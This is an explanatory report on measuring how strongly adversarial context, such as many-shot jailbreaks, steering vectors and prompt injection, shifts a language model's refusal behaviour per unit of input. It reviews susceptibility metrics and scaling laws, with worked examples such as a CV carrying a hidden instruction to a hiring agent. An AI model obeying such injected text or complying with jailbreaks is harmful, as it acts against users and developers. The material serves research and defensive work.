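# Measuring how strongly adversarial context shifts a language model's behaviour per unit of input

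## What is being measured, and in what units?

A language model's susceptibility to adversarial context is the change in a stated behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, per stated unit of hostile input. It quantifies how easy a model is to attack, for example as the percentage-point increase in compliance with harmful requests per hundred tokens. No such rate has become standard. Researchers have built several partial ones in different units, and some use "susceptibility" for largely unrelated quantities.

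### The basic terms

Language models read and write text as tokens. A token is often a word or part of one; OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an English average of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The context is all the text a model has available when it produces its next token: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents or web pages the software has added. Its maximum length is the context window, which Anthropic's *Glossary* compares to working memory. Many experiments fill part of the context with worked examples called shots, such as questions with their answers. After enough shots, a model tends to continue the pattern.

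To turn input text into output text, a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Researchers with access to a model's internals can change these numbers directly, for instance by adding a steering vector, a direction that makes some behaviour more or less likely. "Input" can therefore mean a change to the activations as well as a piece of text.

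Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, but what counts as a refusal depends on the definition. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, count a response as a refusal if any sentence in it says that the assistant cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. A jailbreak is an input that a user, acting as the attacker, gives a model to make it comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this variety "indirect" prompt injection. In its glossary, NIST attributes prompt injection in general to joining untrusted input to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote.

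The usual measure for both kinds of attack is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial inputs that produce the unwanted behaviour. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) used it to describe progress against prompt injection, where success rates fell during 2025. Despite being called a rate, it is a fraction and isn't measured per amount of input. It also means little without knowing the judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack worked) and the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems each truly give way half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes lean towards false alarms on the first system and missed successes on the second. The number of attempts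 can matter even more. If a request succeeds with 1% of answers, the probability of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%. One published comparison used 392 answers for its own method and one for the rival method.

### Susceptibility, from physics to language models

In physics, susceptibility describes how a system responds to a small outside push. A material in a weak magnetic field becomes slightly magnetised; if the field doubles, and is still weak, the magnetisation doubles too. The ratio of magnetisation to field is the magnetic susceptibility. Magnetisation is an average over a great many atoms, each of which fluctuates, and this makes the analogy with a language model reasonable, since a model's refusal rate is also an average over answers that vary from one sample to the next. The general form carries over directly:

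susceptibility = (behaviour with the added input − behaviour without it) ÷ amount of added input

As the added input approaches zero, the ratio becomes a derivative, the slope of the behaviour at the starting point. A material's susceptibility is measured under stated conditions, since a paramagnet responds less as it warms, and a model's figure likewise applies to a given system prompt and given sampling settings. The shift also stops being proportional to the input when the input is large, because compliance cannot rise above 100%, just as magnetisation saturates in a strong field once the atoms have lined up.

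"Susceptibility" already has other meanings in machine learning, so two papers can report it for the same model while measuring different responses to different changes. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the derivative from physics to measure how an average over many possible settings of the network's weights responds to a shift in the data distribution. *Structural Inference* (2025), in the same tradition, defines a "per-token susceptibility" as the response to a change in the weight of one data point, which consists of a token and the text before it. Despite its name, this is not the quantity discussed in this report. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) does study context, but it uses the word for the average difference between a model's answers with and without context, which is not divided by the amount of input.

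### Which behaviour, on which scale

Building a metric of this kind requires choosing a behaviour and a scale for it, a unit of input, and a way to summarise results across the many inputs that someone might add.

A shift in behaviour can be measured on three main scales. Probability is the most familiar. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of a behaviour divided by the probability of its absence, so 50% becomes 0, 1% becomes about −4.6 and 99% about +4.6. The third is a divergence between output distributions, most often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole spread of possible answers before and after the context changes.

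The choice of unit can decide which model looks weaker. Suppose a hostile text adds 2 to the log-odds of compliance for two models, which multiplies their odds by e², or about 7.39. A model that complied 1% of the time goes from odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101, to 0.0746, a probability of about 7%. A model that complied 30% of the time goes from odds of 0.43 to 3.17, a probability of about 76%. The two models shifted equally in log-odds, but their probabilities rose by 6 and 46 percentage points, and the KL divergences are about 0.11 and 0.65 bits.

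If a second text adds another 2 to each model's log-odds, the model at 7% goes to 36%, a rise of 29 points, while the model at 76% goes to 96%, a rise of 20. The ranking in percentage points has reversed, although neither model has changed. Percentage points are still the right scale for estimating how many more harmful answers will reach users. Log-odds are probably better for predicting the effect of the next piece of text, provided that effects add up on that scale, which needs to be tested experimentally.

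KL divergence detects changes that cruder scores miss. Liu and colleagues give the example of a context that cuts the probability of a model's preferred answer from 95% to 51%. A score that checks only the top answer shows no change, although the log-odds fall by about 2.9. But KL divergence has two drawbacks as the numerator of a rate. It has no sign, so a text that makes a model refuse more can score the same as one that makes it refuse less. Liu and colleagues also derive that, for small changes, it grows with the square of the perturbation, so halving the perturbation quarters the divergence. Its slope at zero is therefore always zero, and "divergence per unit of input" depends on how much input the experimenter used.

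Log-odds cannot be observed directly in free-running text. Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt in most of their tests. With ten answers, a model that complies 7% of the time shows no compliance in about half of such trials, so a rise from 1% to 7% would often go unnoticed on any single prompt. Averaging over hundreds of prompts helps. The other remedy is to read the model's own probabilities for the opening of its answer. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) adds up the probabilities of first tokens typical of refusal ("I'm", as in "I'm sorry"), does the same for first tokens typical of compliance ("Sure", "Here"), and takes the logarithm of the ratio. The result is close to a log-odds, and would be exactly a log-odds if every answer began with a token from one of the two lists. The lists fitted one model well, since all 300 refusals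 opened with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". The paper still treats the score as a proxy and reports it separately from results on complete answers, because control over the first token did not guarantee control over what followed.

Other opening phrases are worse proxies for refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scores refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, by the log-probability of the words "I can't". This proxy accounts for about 88% of the refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled responses, but on a balanced sample its area under the ROC curve for separating refusals from compliance was only 0.764, so it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one about three times in four. Even a precise slope in such a score may be a poor guide to the slope in refusal itself.

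### Which unit, and which inputs

The token count for the same text varies with the model and the language, so a token is not a fixed unit of input. Anthropic gives about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models, and OpenAI gives about four. A text of 7,000 characters is therefore about 2,000 tokens by Anthropic's figure and 1,750 by OpenAI's. The same shift in behaviour would look 14% larger per token by OpenAI's figure.

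A shot is a more natural unit where an attacker or experimenter adds whole examples, though shots differ in length between studies. Bits measure how much information a text carries. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, and a predictable token carries far fewer, so a hundred tokens of near-random characters are a much larger input in bits than a hundred tokens of boilerplate. The usual unit for changes to activations is the norm, or length, of the vector that the experimenter adds. This unit is the hardest to compare between models. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), the largest dose was 4,096 for one model and between 13 and 77 for the rest, because the models' internal numbers run on different scales. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring dose in multiples of a shift that occurs naturally in each model, the average change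 in its activations when a harm-related word replaces a neutral one.

Even with the unit settled, the effect of adding one word varies too much across words and models for a single "per word" figure to describe it. Zhang and colleagues added a single harm-related word, unrelated to the request, to the end of 130 prompts that eight models had all been willing to answer. Refusal rose in every model, by between 10 and 49 points. They then drew words from across the vocabulary of one model, Qwen3.5-4B, and appended them to prompts that it refused about half the time. Words from the top of their ranking raised refusal by 37 points, and words from the bottom lowered it by 17.

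Researchers therefore need to say how the metric summarises over inputs. An average over ordinary text describes the effect a typical user will see. A measurement along a chosen direction, such as one family of jailbreaks or one steering vector, describes the response to that direction only. The worst case is the largest change that any input of a given size could cause. Certified bounds address it by proving that no change within a certain radius can flip a decision. These figures can differ greatly. For example, if one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 adds 3 to the log-odds of compliance and the others add nothing, the average effect per token is 0.00003 and the worst case is 3. An attacker who can search will find that token, so a low average is little reassurance. But a worst-case figure may describe an input that no one will ever come across by accident.

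### Slope, average slope and crossover point

Behaviour seldom changes in a straight line as input accumulates, and a "rate" can then mean several things. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a curve on which to define them. They gave open models of seven to nine billion parameters up to 128 shots that answered yes-or-no questions in the manner of some persona, a narcissistic one for example, and recorded the probability that the next answer would match it. Their formula is

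log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

where N is the number of shots and b is the baseline, the log-odds before any shots. The constant γ sets how strongly the model responds to shots, and α, when it lies between 0 and 1, makes later shots count for less than earlier ones. The last term belongs to steering (m is the multiplier on the steering vector) and is zero without it. Turned back into probability, the formula gives an S-shaped curve: little movement at first, then a rapid rise, then a plateau. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, predictions on held-out data correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. The fit is to averages over many contexts, however, and the tasks had clean two-way answers, which real jailbreaks do not.

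In an invented example with no steering, b = −5, γ = 1.25 and α = 0.5. The slope at a point is how fast the behaviour is changing at that amount of input. In log-odds, it falls steadily from 0.31 per shot at 4 shots to 0.16 at 16 and 0.08 at 64. In probability, it rises from 2.2 percentage points per shot at 4 shots to 3.9 at 16, then falls to 0.05 at 64. At zero shots the formula gives an infinite slope in log-odds, which is an artefact of the power law, so the slope should not be quoted there. The average slope is the total change over an interval divided by the interval's length. In log-odds, it is 5/16, or 0.31 per shot, from 0 to 16 shots and about 0.10 from 16 to 64. Because the average depends on the interval, a study should report both.

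The crossover point is the amount of input at which the unwanted behaviour becomes more likely than not, which is where the log-odds pass through zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives

crossover point = (−(b + a·m)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

and with the numbers above it comes to 16 shots. Bigelow and colleagues found that crossover points calculated in this way correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. Unlike the slopes, it is an amount of input and not a rate. It is easy to grasp and fairly insensitive to the choice between probability and log-odds, since both scales agree on where 50% lies, but it depends on the baseline as much as on the response.

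### A high baseline and a steep response

Two quite different weaknesses can produce the same attack success rate. We can compare the model above, now called Model B, with an invented Model A that has b = −1, γ = 0.25 and, as before, α = 0.5.

| Shots | Model A: probability of the unwanted behaviour | Model B: probability of the unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 38% | 8% |
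| 16 | 50% | 50% |
| 64 | 73% | 99% |

At 16 shots, the attack succeeds 50% of the time on both models, and they have the same crossover point. Model A misbehaves about a quarter of the time without any attack, and the attack adds little to that. Model B rarely misbehaves without adversarial context, but its rate of misbehaviour rises quickly as context is added. Model A therefore looks much worse than Model B at 4 shots, but much better at 64.

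High baselines are common. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed to refuse 37% of the harmful prompts in the labelled set behind *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, with no attack applied. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a large jailbreak evaluation in which unaltered requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. They attribute much of this to the test set, since they judged only one of ten "harmful" requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. The baseline therefore depends partly on the prompts, and so does any attack success rate that does not subtract it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different vulnerabilities and call for different defences.

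Subtracting the baseline is necessary, but a measurement at a single steering strength can still mislead. Pinto compared the effect of the same steering vector on models in ordinary chat and on the same models working as agents with tools. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect ranged from 0.067 to 1.108 depending on the strength, so the model seemed anywhere from nearly immune to slightly more responsive when working as an agent. Measurements at several strengths, on both sides of the steep part of the response curve, are needed to tell whether the curve has moved sideways (the same effect occurs at a different strength) or changed in height.

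The difference affects how much further safety training helps. If that training lowers the baseline log-odds by 2 in each of the invented models without changing the response to shots, Model A's crossover point moves from 16 shots to 144, while Model B's moves only to about 31.

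## How is the influence of ordinary context measured?

The most developed measure of how much context affects a model comes from research on factual questions, not attacks. A model asked for the capital of Slovenia can draw on its training or on text placed before the question, and the two may disagree. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson et al., 2024) proposes two scores for how much the text influences the answer. The persuasion score applies to a single context, while the susceptibility score applies to a question and averages over many contexts, which need not be hostile.

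### Mutual information between contexts and answers

Take a fixed question q and a set of contexts, each with a probability p(c). For each context the model has a distribution over answers, p(A | c, q). Averaging these over all the contexts gives p(A | q), the best guess of someone who doesn't know which context the model has read. The persuasion score is the KL divergence between the two:

persuasion(c, q) = KL( p(A | c, q) ‖ p(A | q) )

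Susceptibility is the average persuasion score:

susceptibility(q) = Σ p(c) · persuasion(c, q) = I(C; A | q)

The last expression is the mutual information between contexts and answers, or how much learning the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. It equals the difference between two entropies, H(A | q) − H(A | C, q), where entropy is the uncertainty in a distribution (one bit for a fair coin). Susceptibility is therefore zero if the answer doesn't depend on the context, and reaches its maximum, H(A | q), if the context completely determines the answer. Du and colleagues give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

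Suppose a model with no context answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time. Of two equally likely contexts, context A leaves the figure at 90% and context B cuts it to 10%. The average across the two contexts is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the context is known, the answers split 90 to 10, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The susceptibility is the difference, 0.531 bits, and each context has a persuasion score of 0.531 bits.

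That is an odd score for context A, which changed nothing. It arises because the reference point is the average over contexts and not the model's answer without any. Measured from the no-context answer, A scores 0 and B scores 2.54 bits, a mean of 1.27. The two measures are related by

mean divergence from the no-context answer = susceptibility + KL( average answer ‖ no-context answer )

and the last term here is 0.74 bits. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, prove this identity for random changes to a prompt and use it to show that the no-context version can never be the smaller of the two.

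Papers do not always make the difference clear. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the persuasion score as a comparison of answers before and after the context, which is the no-context version. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) explicitly uses a no-context baseline to measure how context changes how often a model picks a feminine pronoun. An attack is an attempt to move a model away from what it would otherwise have done, so the no-context baseline is usually the right one for safety work.

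### What the scores showed on factual questions

Du and colleagues built their test from YAGO, a database of facts. For each of 122 relations, such as "capital of", they took 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 had invented. They then generated 600 one-sentence contexts from templates. Some contexts stated a fact plainly, some stated it emphatically ("Definitely, …") and some denied it. Half of the questions were open ("What is the capital of …?") and half were closed (yes or no). They tested six models from Pythia, a family of open research models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. As a shortcut, they used next-token probabilities instead of the probabilities of complete answers.

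Contexts that named the entity in the question were more persuasive than those that didn't for at least 95% of relations when the questions were open and at least 83% when they were closed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and 61 of the 122 with closed ones. This fits the idea that knowledge from training makes a model somewhat less susceptible to context, although the difference wasn't significant for many relations.

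The researchers also checked whether contexts with higher persuasion scores were the ones that changed the model's answer. For open questions, contexts that led the model to adopt their answer scored significantly higher in 59% of relations. For closed questions, this was true in 34%. Refusing or complying is more like answering yes or no than naming a capital, so the score is weakest for the kind of behaviour that matters most in attacks.

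Part of the trouble is that a divergence has no direction. Denials differed significantly from plain statements in persuasiveness for 88% of relations with closed questions, but they were more persuasive for some and less for others. Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is a targeted persuasion score:

targeted score = distance(no-context answers, target) − distance(answers with context, target)

The researcher assigns a weight to moving probability from one answer to another, and the distance is the smallest weighted total needed to turn one distribution into the other. For film ratings, moving probability from 4 to 5 can have a smaller weight than moving it from 2 to 5. In the simplest version, moving probability onto the target answer has weight 1 and every other move has weight 0, so the score is the change in the target's probability. With "no" as the target in the example above, context A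 scores 0 and context B scores 0.8. If the target is compliance with a harmful request, dividing this score by the length of the text gives the basic susceptibility ratio.

Even a per-token figure would not show the effect of position. Nguyen and colleagues placed contradictory statements at different points in a context and found that those at the start or end had more influence than those in the middle. This pattern appeared in the model's probabilities but not in its top answers.

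### Fisher susceptibility

Estimating susceptibility directly requires running the model once for every context, which meant 600 runs per question in Du and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues replaced this sampling of contexts with a calculation at the question itself.

A model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. Let θ(q) be the question's embeddings, joined into one long vector. Adding a context is treated as a shift, δ, in that vector. Unlike a piece of text, this shift can be made arbitrarily small, as calculus requires.

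The next step is to expand the divergence between the answers at θ(q) + δ and those at θ(q). The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when δ is zero, so the first-order term vanishes. That leaves the quadratic growth mentioned earlier:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ J δ

where J is the Fisher information matrix:

J = E[ ∇log p(a) · ∇log p(a)ᵀ ]

The gradient ∇ gives the rate at which the log-probability of an answer a changes with each coordinate of the embedding, and E averages over the model's own answers. If δ points in a direction in which the answer probabilities change quickly, δᵀJδ is large.

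Contexts differ, so δ must be averaged out. If the shifts have mean m and covariance matrix S (which describes how they spread around that mean), a standard identity gives

E[ δᵀ J δ ] = Tr(SJ) + mᵀ J m

where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Liu and colleagues finally set m to zero and S to the identity matrix, so that contexts push equally in all directions and by the same typical amount. Only Tr(J) is left, after dropping the factor of ½, and this is Fisher susceptibility.

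The researchers say that the last assumption is "not theoretically motivated" and appeal to experiment instead. The assumption is hard to believe of real text, because sentences are patterned and a jailbreak is found by searching for a direction that matters. The shift itself is also a problem, because adding a context makes the input longer. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt Geometry*, about a closely related measure, that subtracting one prompt's embeddings from another's makes sense only if the two have the same number of tokens in matching positions. The final formula contains no context, so Fisher susceptibility is best understood as the sensitivity of the answer to small random changes in the question.

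For a behaviour with two outcomes the formula becomes simple enough to interpret. If the model complies with probability p, and z is the log-odds of compliance, then

Tr(J) = p(1 − p) · |∇z|²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a model that complies half the time and 0.0099 for one that complies 1% of the time. Two models whose log-odds respond equally to a change in the input can therefore differ by a factor of 25 in Fisher susceptibility, only because one was less likely to comply to begin with. A model with a low score may still have a steep response like Model B's.

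### Does the shortcut work?

Liu and colleagues compared it with the sampled version on the same 122 relations, using 48,800 questions in all. It was 70 times faster than sampling 256 contexts per question and 30 times faster than sampling 128. For Llama-3-8B, the whole set took 20 minutes instead of 10 hours.

Across all 14 models, the rank (Spearman) correlation between the fast and sampled scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.78 on open questions and from 0.18 to 0.47 on closed ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had some of the higher correlations, at 0.76 and 0.47 respectively. The fast score is therefore good enough to sort open questions roughly into more and less susceptible, but it would be a poor basis for comparing individual yes-or-no behaviours.

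The Fisher version also did not detect the effect of familiarity. Real entities were slightly but consistently less susceptible than invented ones under sampling, but about equally susceptible under the Fisher version. Liu and colleagues suggest that their assumption about the shifts may be the cause. This seems likely, because a model's knowledge of an entity should protect it most against contexts that contradict that knowledge, and the Fisher score contains no information about what any context says.

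Their results on model size and training come from the sampled version, so they don't depend on the shortcut. Average susceptibility was 0.30 nats in the smallest Pythia model and 0.34 in one about a hundred times larger. In GPT-2 it was 0.34 in the smallest version and 0.29 in the largest. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised the average from 0.34 to 0.57 nats in Llama-2-7B and from 0.37 to 0.39 in Llama-3-8B, although on closed questions alone the Llama-3 figure fell from 0.13 to 0.10. The phrasing of the question mattered far more than size. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sentences for the model to complete averaged 1.05 nats, and the same questions in question-and-answer form averaged 0.27.

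These results don't show that safety training fails or that large models are as easy to attack as small ones. The contexts were statements about capitals and similar topics, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. A rise in susceptibility after instruction tuning is also partly what developers want, because an assistant that ignores the document it has just been given is useless. The score does not distinguish this responsiveness from a weakness for hostile text.

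A more demanding test is to predict the effect of particular edits. Cavanagh and colleagues took 200 messages that a bank's customers might send to a chatbot and made 50 different single-token changes to each. They put the actual shift δ into the Fisher formula, so they didn't need to assume random directions, and compared the prediction with the real change in the model's next-token probabilities. For GPT-2, the average rank correlation within a message was 0.35, against 0.06 for the plain distance between embeddings. For Qwen3-0.6B, a small modern chat model, it was 0.22, about the same as the 0.21 for plain distance.

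The failure comes from evaluating the matrix only at the original prompt. When Cavanagh and colleagues instead added up the sensitivity along a straight line from the old prompt to the new one, the correlations rose to 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.90 for Qwen. Sensitivity peaked between the two prompts, where it was about four times its value at the ends in GPT-2 and 1.6 times in Qwen. So the expansion is accurate for tiny changes, but even one new token is too large a change. The better version doesn't save computation either, because it needs six passes through the model, while a single ordinary pass on the edited prompt gives the exact answer.

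The local estimate can be badly wrong. In one example, a customer writes that someone has stolen their card and asks "can you shut it down". Replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen reply entirely in French. This was the largest shift among the 50 edits, but the estimate at the original prompt ranked it 26th. An attacker would look for this kind of small edit, which switches a model into a different mode of behaviour.

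### Susceptibilities of the weights

The weight-based "susceptibilities" mentioned earlier come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics concerned with models in which many different weight settings behave alike. *Structural Inference* starts with a probability distribution over a network's weights, concentrated near their trained values. It then takes one component of the network, such as an attention head (a part that moves information between tokens), and a quantity φ that tracks how the model's overall error varies as the weights of that component vary. Mixing a fraction h of new data, computer code for example, into the original data shifts the distribution over weights, and with it the average of φ. The susceptibility is the rate of that shift:

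χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here n is the number of data points, β controls how tightly the weights cluster, and ΔL is the error on the new data minus the error on the original data. The covariance form is convenient because estimating it requires only samples of the weights under the original data.

Unlike mutual information, these values can be positive or negative. A negative value for a token suggests that the component helps to predict it, and a positive value suggests that the component hinders that prediction. Wang, Baker and colleagues calculated these values for the 16 attention heads of a three-million-parameter model at several stages of training in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025). They used the results to map how the model's internal structure developed, and found a previously unnoticed structure for counting spaces. This method varies the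 weights and keeps the text fixed, so a large χ is not evidence that a prompt could change a model's answers.

### Applying the measures to attacks

Du and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information depends on which contexts go into the average. This dependence is severe for attacks. For example, a hypothetical model might comply with a harmful request 1% of the time, and each text in a set of 600 might either raise this to 99% or have no effect.

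| Texts that work | Susceptibility (mutual information) | Mean divergence from the no-context answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 600 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 of 600 | 0.011 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 300 of 600 | 0.92 bits | 3.25 bits |
| 600 of 600 | 0 bits | 6.50 bits |

If every text works, susceptibility is zero, because knowing which text the model read doesn't help predict what it will do. A model that every text breaks therefore gets the same score as one that no text can break. Switching to the no-context baseline fixes this, but not the problem in the second row, where only one of 600 texts is a working jailbreak. That text has a persuasion score of 6.3 bits but barely changes either average, so here too a low average can't replace a worst-case measure.

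Du and colleagues' set is similarly diluted. Only six of the 600 contexts mention any given entity, so 99% of the sentences in the average are about something else. This is reasonable for estimating how stray text affects a model. A researcher studying attacks would have to choose a set of hostile texts instead, and the result would depend on that set as much as on the model.

Not dividing by context length did little harm in the original experiments, where every context was a short sentence. It matters more for attacks, which can range from a single phrase to several pages.

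The Fisher trace is easier to turn into a rate. A trace is a sum over coordinates, and each coordinate belongs to one token's embedding, so the total for a passage is the sum of its tokens' separate contributions. Štorek and colleagues apply it in this way to find which parts of a prompt influenced an AI agent's action. They add random noise with zero mean and equal variance in every direction to the embeddings of a chosen passage, and ask how much the next token reveals about the noise. Liu and colleagues' unjustified assumption becomes true by construction, at the price that the measure now describes noise and not other texts someone might write. For noise of variance τ they prove that

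information revealed ≤ (τ/2) · Tr(J) + terms that shrink faster than τ

with every step of the proof checked by computer. The guarantee holds as the noise becomes very small, and doesn't extend to replacing one sentence with another.

In their worked example, a hiring agent reads a CV that contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate. The estimated flow into the recommendation is 82 bits from the injected instruction, 27 from the system prompt and 16 from the rest of the text. They then tested the method on six open models and three benchmarks, two for prompt injection and one for privacy leaks. For each action the agent took, they used the benchmarks' labels to count how many of the 50 most influential tokens were injected or private text. This count separated successful attacks and leaks from harmless runs with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. *Jacobian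 Scopes* (2026) describes similar scores for single tokens, including one that tracks only the direction in which the model's prediction is most sensitive.

This is good evidence that local sensitivity can locate hostile text once an agent is acting on it, but weaker evidence about how vulnerable a given model is. Štorek and colleagues found that scores from a model with 0.6 billion parameters worked almost as well as the agent's own, even when the agent was 200 times larger and from another developer. This helps defenders who can't access the internals of the model they use, but it suggests that the ranking depends more on the text than on the model processing it.

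A passage can influence a model without being harmful. For example, a web page that an agent was asked to summarise should influence the summary. Štorek and colleagues therefore pass the most influential passages to a second language model, which decides whether to allow the action.

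## How much does each added piece of adversarial context change behaviour?

The most direct way to learn how quickly adversarial context changes a model's behaviour is to add it piece by piece and record the result. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled the context with example dialogues, or shots, in which an assistant behaved badly, then asked a final question and measured how often the model behaved badly too. Most of their tests used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. The attack never worked with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256, on behaviours ranging from insulting the user to giving violent or deceitful answers. The rate of harmful answers was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens.

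### The many-shot power law

A success rate can stay at zero until an attack is close to working. Anil and colleagues therefore also recorded the negative log-probability of particular unwanted answers, which is zero when the model is certain to give that answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. A fall from 10 to 8, for example, multiplies the probability by about 7, although it is still only about 1 in 3,000. Averaged over many questions and many sets of shots, this quantity followed a power law:

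negative log-probability = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the floor it approaches as the attacker adds shots. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, with steepness α and intercept log C.

The same form fitted harmless tasks such as general-knowledge questions. This suggests that the attack works through in-context learning, a model's ordinary ability to pick up a task from examples, and that it may be hard to remove the attack without damaging that ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer shots.

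Negative log-probability directly measures the behaviour when the answer is yes or no, but it is a proxy for longer answers because it measures the probability of one exact wording. The values for insulting answers were above 100, so the model would almost never have produced those exact words, but it could have insulted the user in many other ways. A curve for long answers therefore can't be converted into an attack success rate without further measurements.

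### From a curve to an effect per shot

Differentiating the power law gives the marginal effect, the amount by which one more shot raises the log-probability of the unwanted answer:

marginal effect = αC·n^(−α−1)

Each shot lowers the negative log-probability by less than the one before. In an invented example with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the negative log-probability after n shots is 8/√n.

| Shots | Negative log-probability | Probability | Marginal effect per shot |
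|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% | 0.063 |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% | 0.008 |

Between 4 and 16 shots, the log-probability rises by 2 over 12 shots, or 0.17 per shot. Between 16 and 64, it rises by 1 over 48 shots, or 0.021 per shot, one-eighth as much. The gain in probability per shot falls by only about half, from 0.98 to 0.48 percentage points.

Dividing the change per shot by the length of a shot in tokens gives the change per token. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) equates about 256 shots with 32,000 tokens, or 125 tokens each. At that length, the log-probability in the example rises by 1.33 per thousand tokens between 500 and 2,000 tokens, but by only 0.17 per thousand between 2,000 and 8,000. An average slope per thousand tokens therefore means little without the range it covers.

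When K is zero, doubling the number of shots always multiplies the negative log-probability by the same factor, 2^(−α), which is about 0.71 in the example. The exponent α is also the same whether context is measured in shots or tokens, as long as the shots are of similar length, because converting between them changes only C. If the power law holds, α is the closest thing to a single rate for the whole curve, but readers also need C to know where the curve starts.

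### What safety training does to the curve

Anil and colleagues tracked both parameters through the two usual stages of training a chat model, supervised learning from example answers and reinforcement learning from ratings. Both stages raised C and left α roughly unchanged. The number of shots needed to reach a given probability is proportional to C^(1/α), so with α at 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of shots needed. This helps protect a model with a short context window, but an attacker with enough room in the window can still add shots until the attack works.

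They then trained models to give harmless answers to many-shot attacks of up to ten shots, and tested them on attacks of up to 30 shots. This training again raised the intercept and left the exponent largely unchanged.

Ackerman and Panickssery reached a different conclusion with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples that mixed attacks and suitable refusals with ordinary conversations, and the slope for insults went from −0.013 to 0.001. A slope of zero means extra shots no longer help the attacker. For one set of harmful questions, the slope stayed negative, at −0.011. They projected that attacks on this set would begin to work at about 256 shots, roughly four times as much text as their context window held. At 48 shots, the longest attack they could test on most of the sets, fine-tuning almost eliminated successful jailbreaks.

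The length of the training examples may explain much of the disagreement. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 49 or 65 shots, depending on the behaviour, and tested on no more than 48, so nearly all their tests fell within the range the model had seen. Anil and colleagues tested at three times the length they had trained on. Training may flatten the curve at the lengths it covers and have less effect beyond them. If so, the important unknown is the slope at untested lengths. The two studies also used different models.

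A defence can work well at a given attack length without changing the model's weights. When Anil and colleagues added warning text before and after a 205-shot attack, its success rate in one category fell from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals instead lowered the rate only to 54%.

### A Bayesian explanation

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) explains these curves as a form of inference. On this account, the model starts with a probability for each of several tasks it might be meant to perform, such as answering as a safe assistant or as a harmful one. It treats each shot as evidence, updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem, and answers according to the resulting mixture of tasks.

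With two tasks, the law has a simple form. Let ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ be the prior probabilities of the harmful and the safe task, and let P⁺ and P⁻ be the probabilities that each task gives to the answers in the shots. After n shots,

log-odds of the harmful task = log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + n·E·log(P⁺/P⁻)

where E is an efficiency coefficient, fitted to the data, that allows for shots being more or less informative. If w is the resulting probability of the harmful task, the probability of the harmful answer is w·P⁺ + (1 − w)·P⁻. It follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at P⁺.

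Under this law, every shot adds the same amount to the log-odds of the harmful task. Suppose those odds start at 1 to 1,000 and double with each shot. They become even after about 10 shots, or about 13 if safety training cuts the prior odds tenfold and changes nothing else. A lower prior therefore adds a fixed number to the shots an attack needs, whereas under the power law a higher C multiplies that number. The choice of law greatly affects how much protection safety training appears to give.

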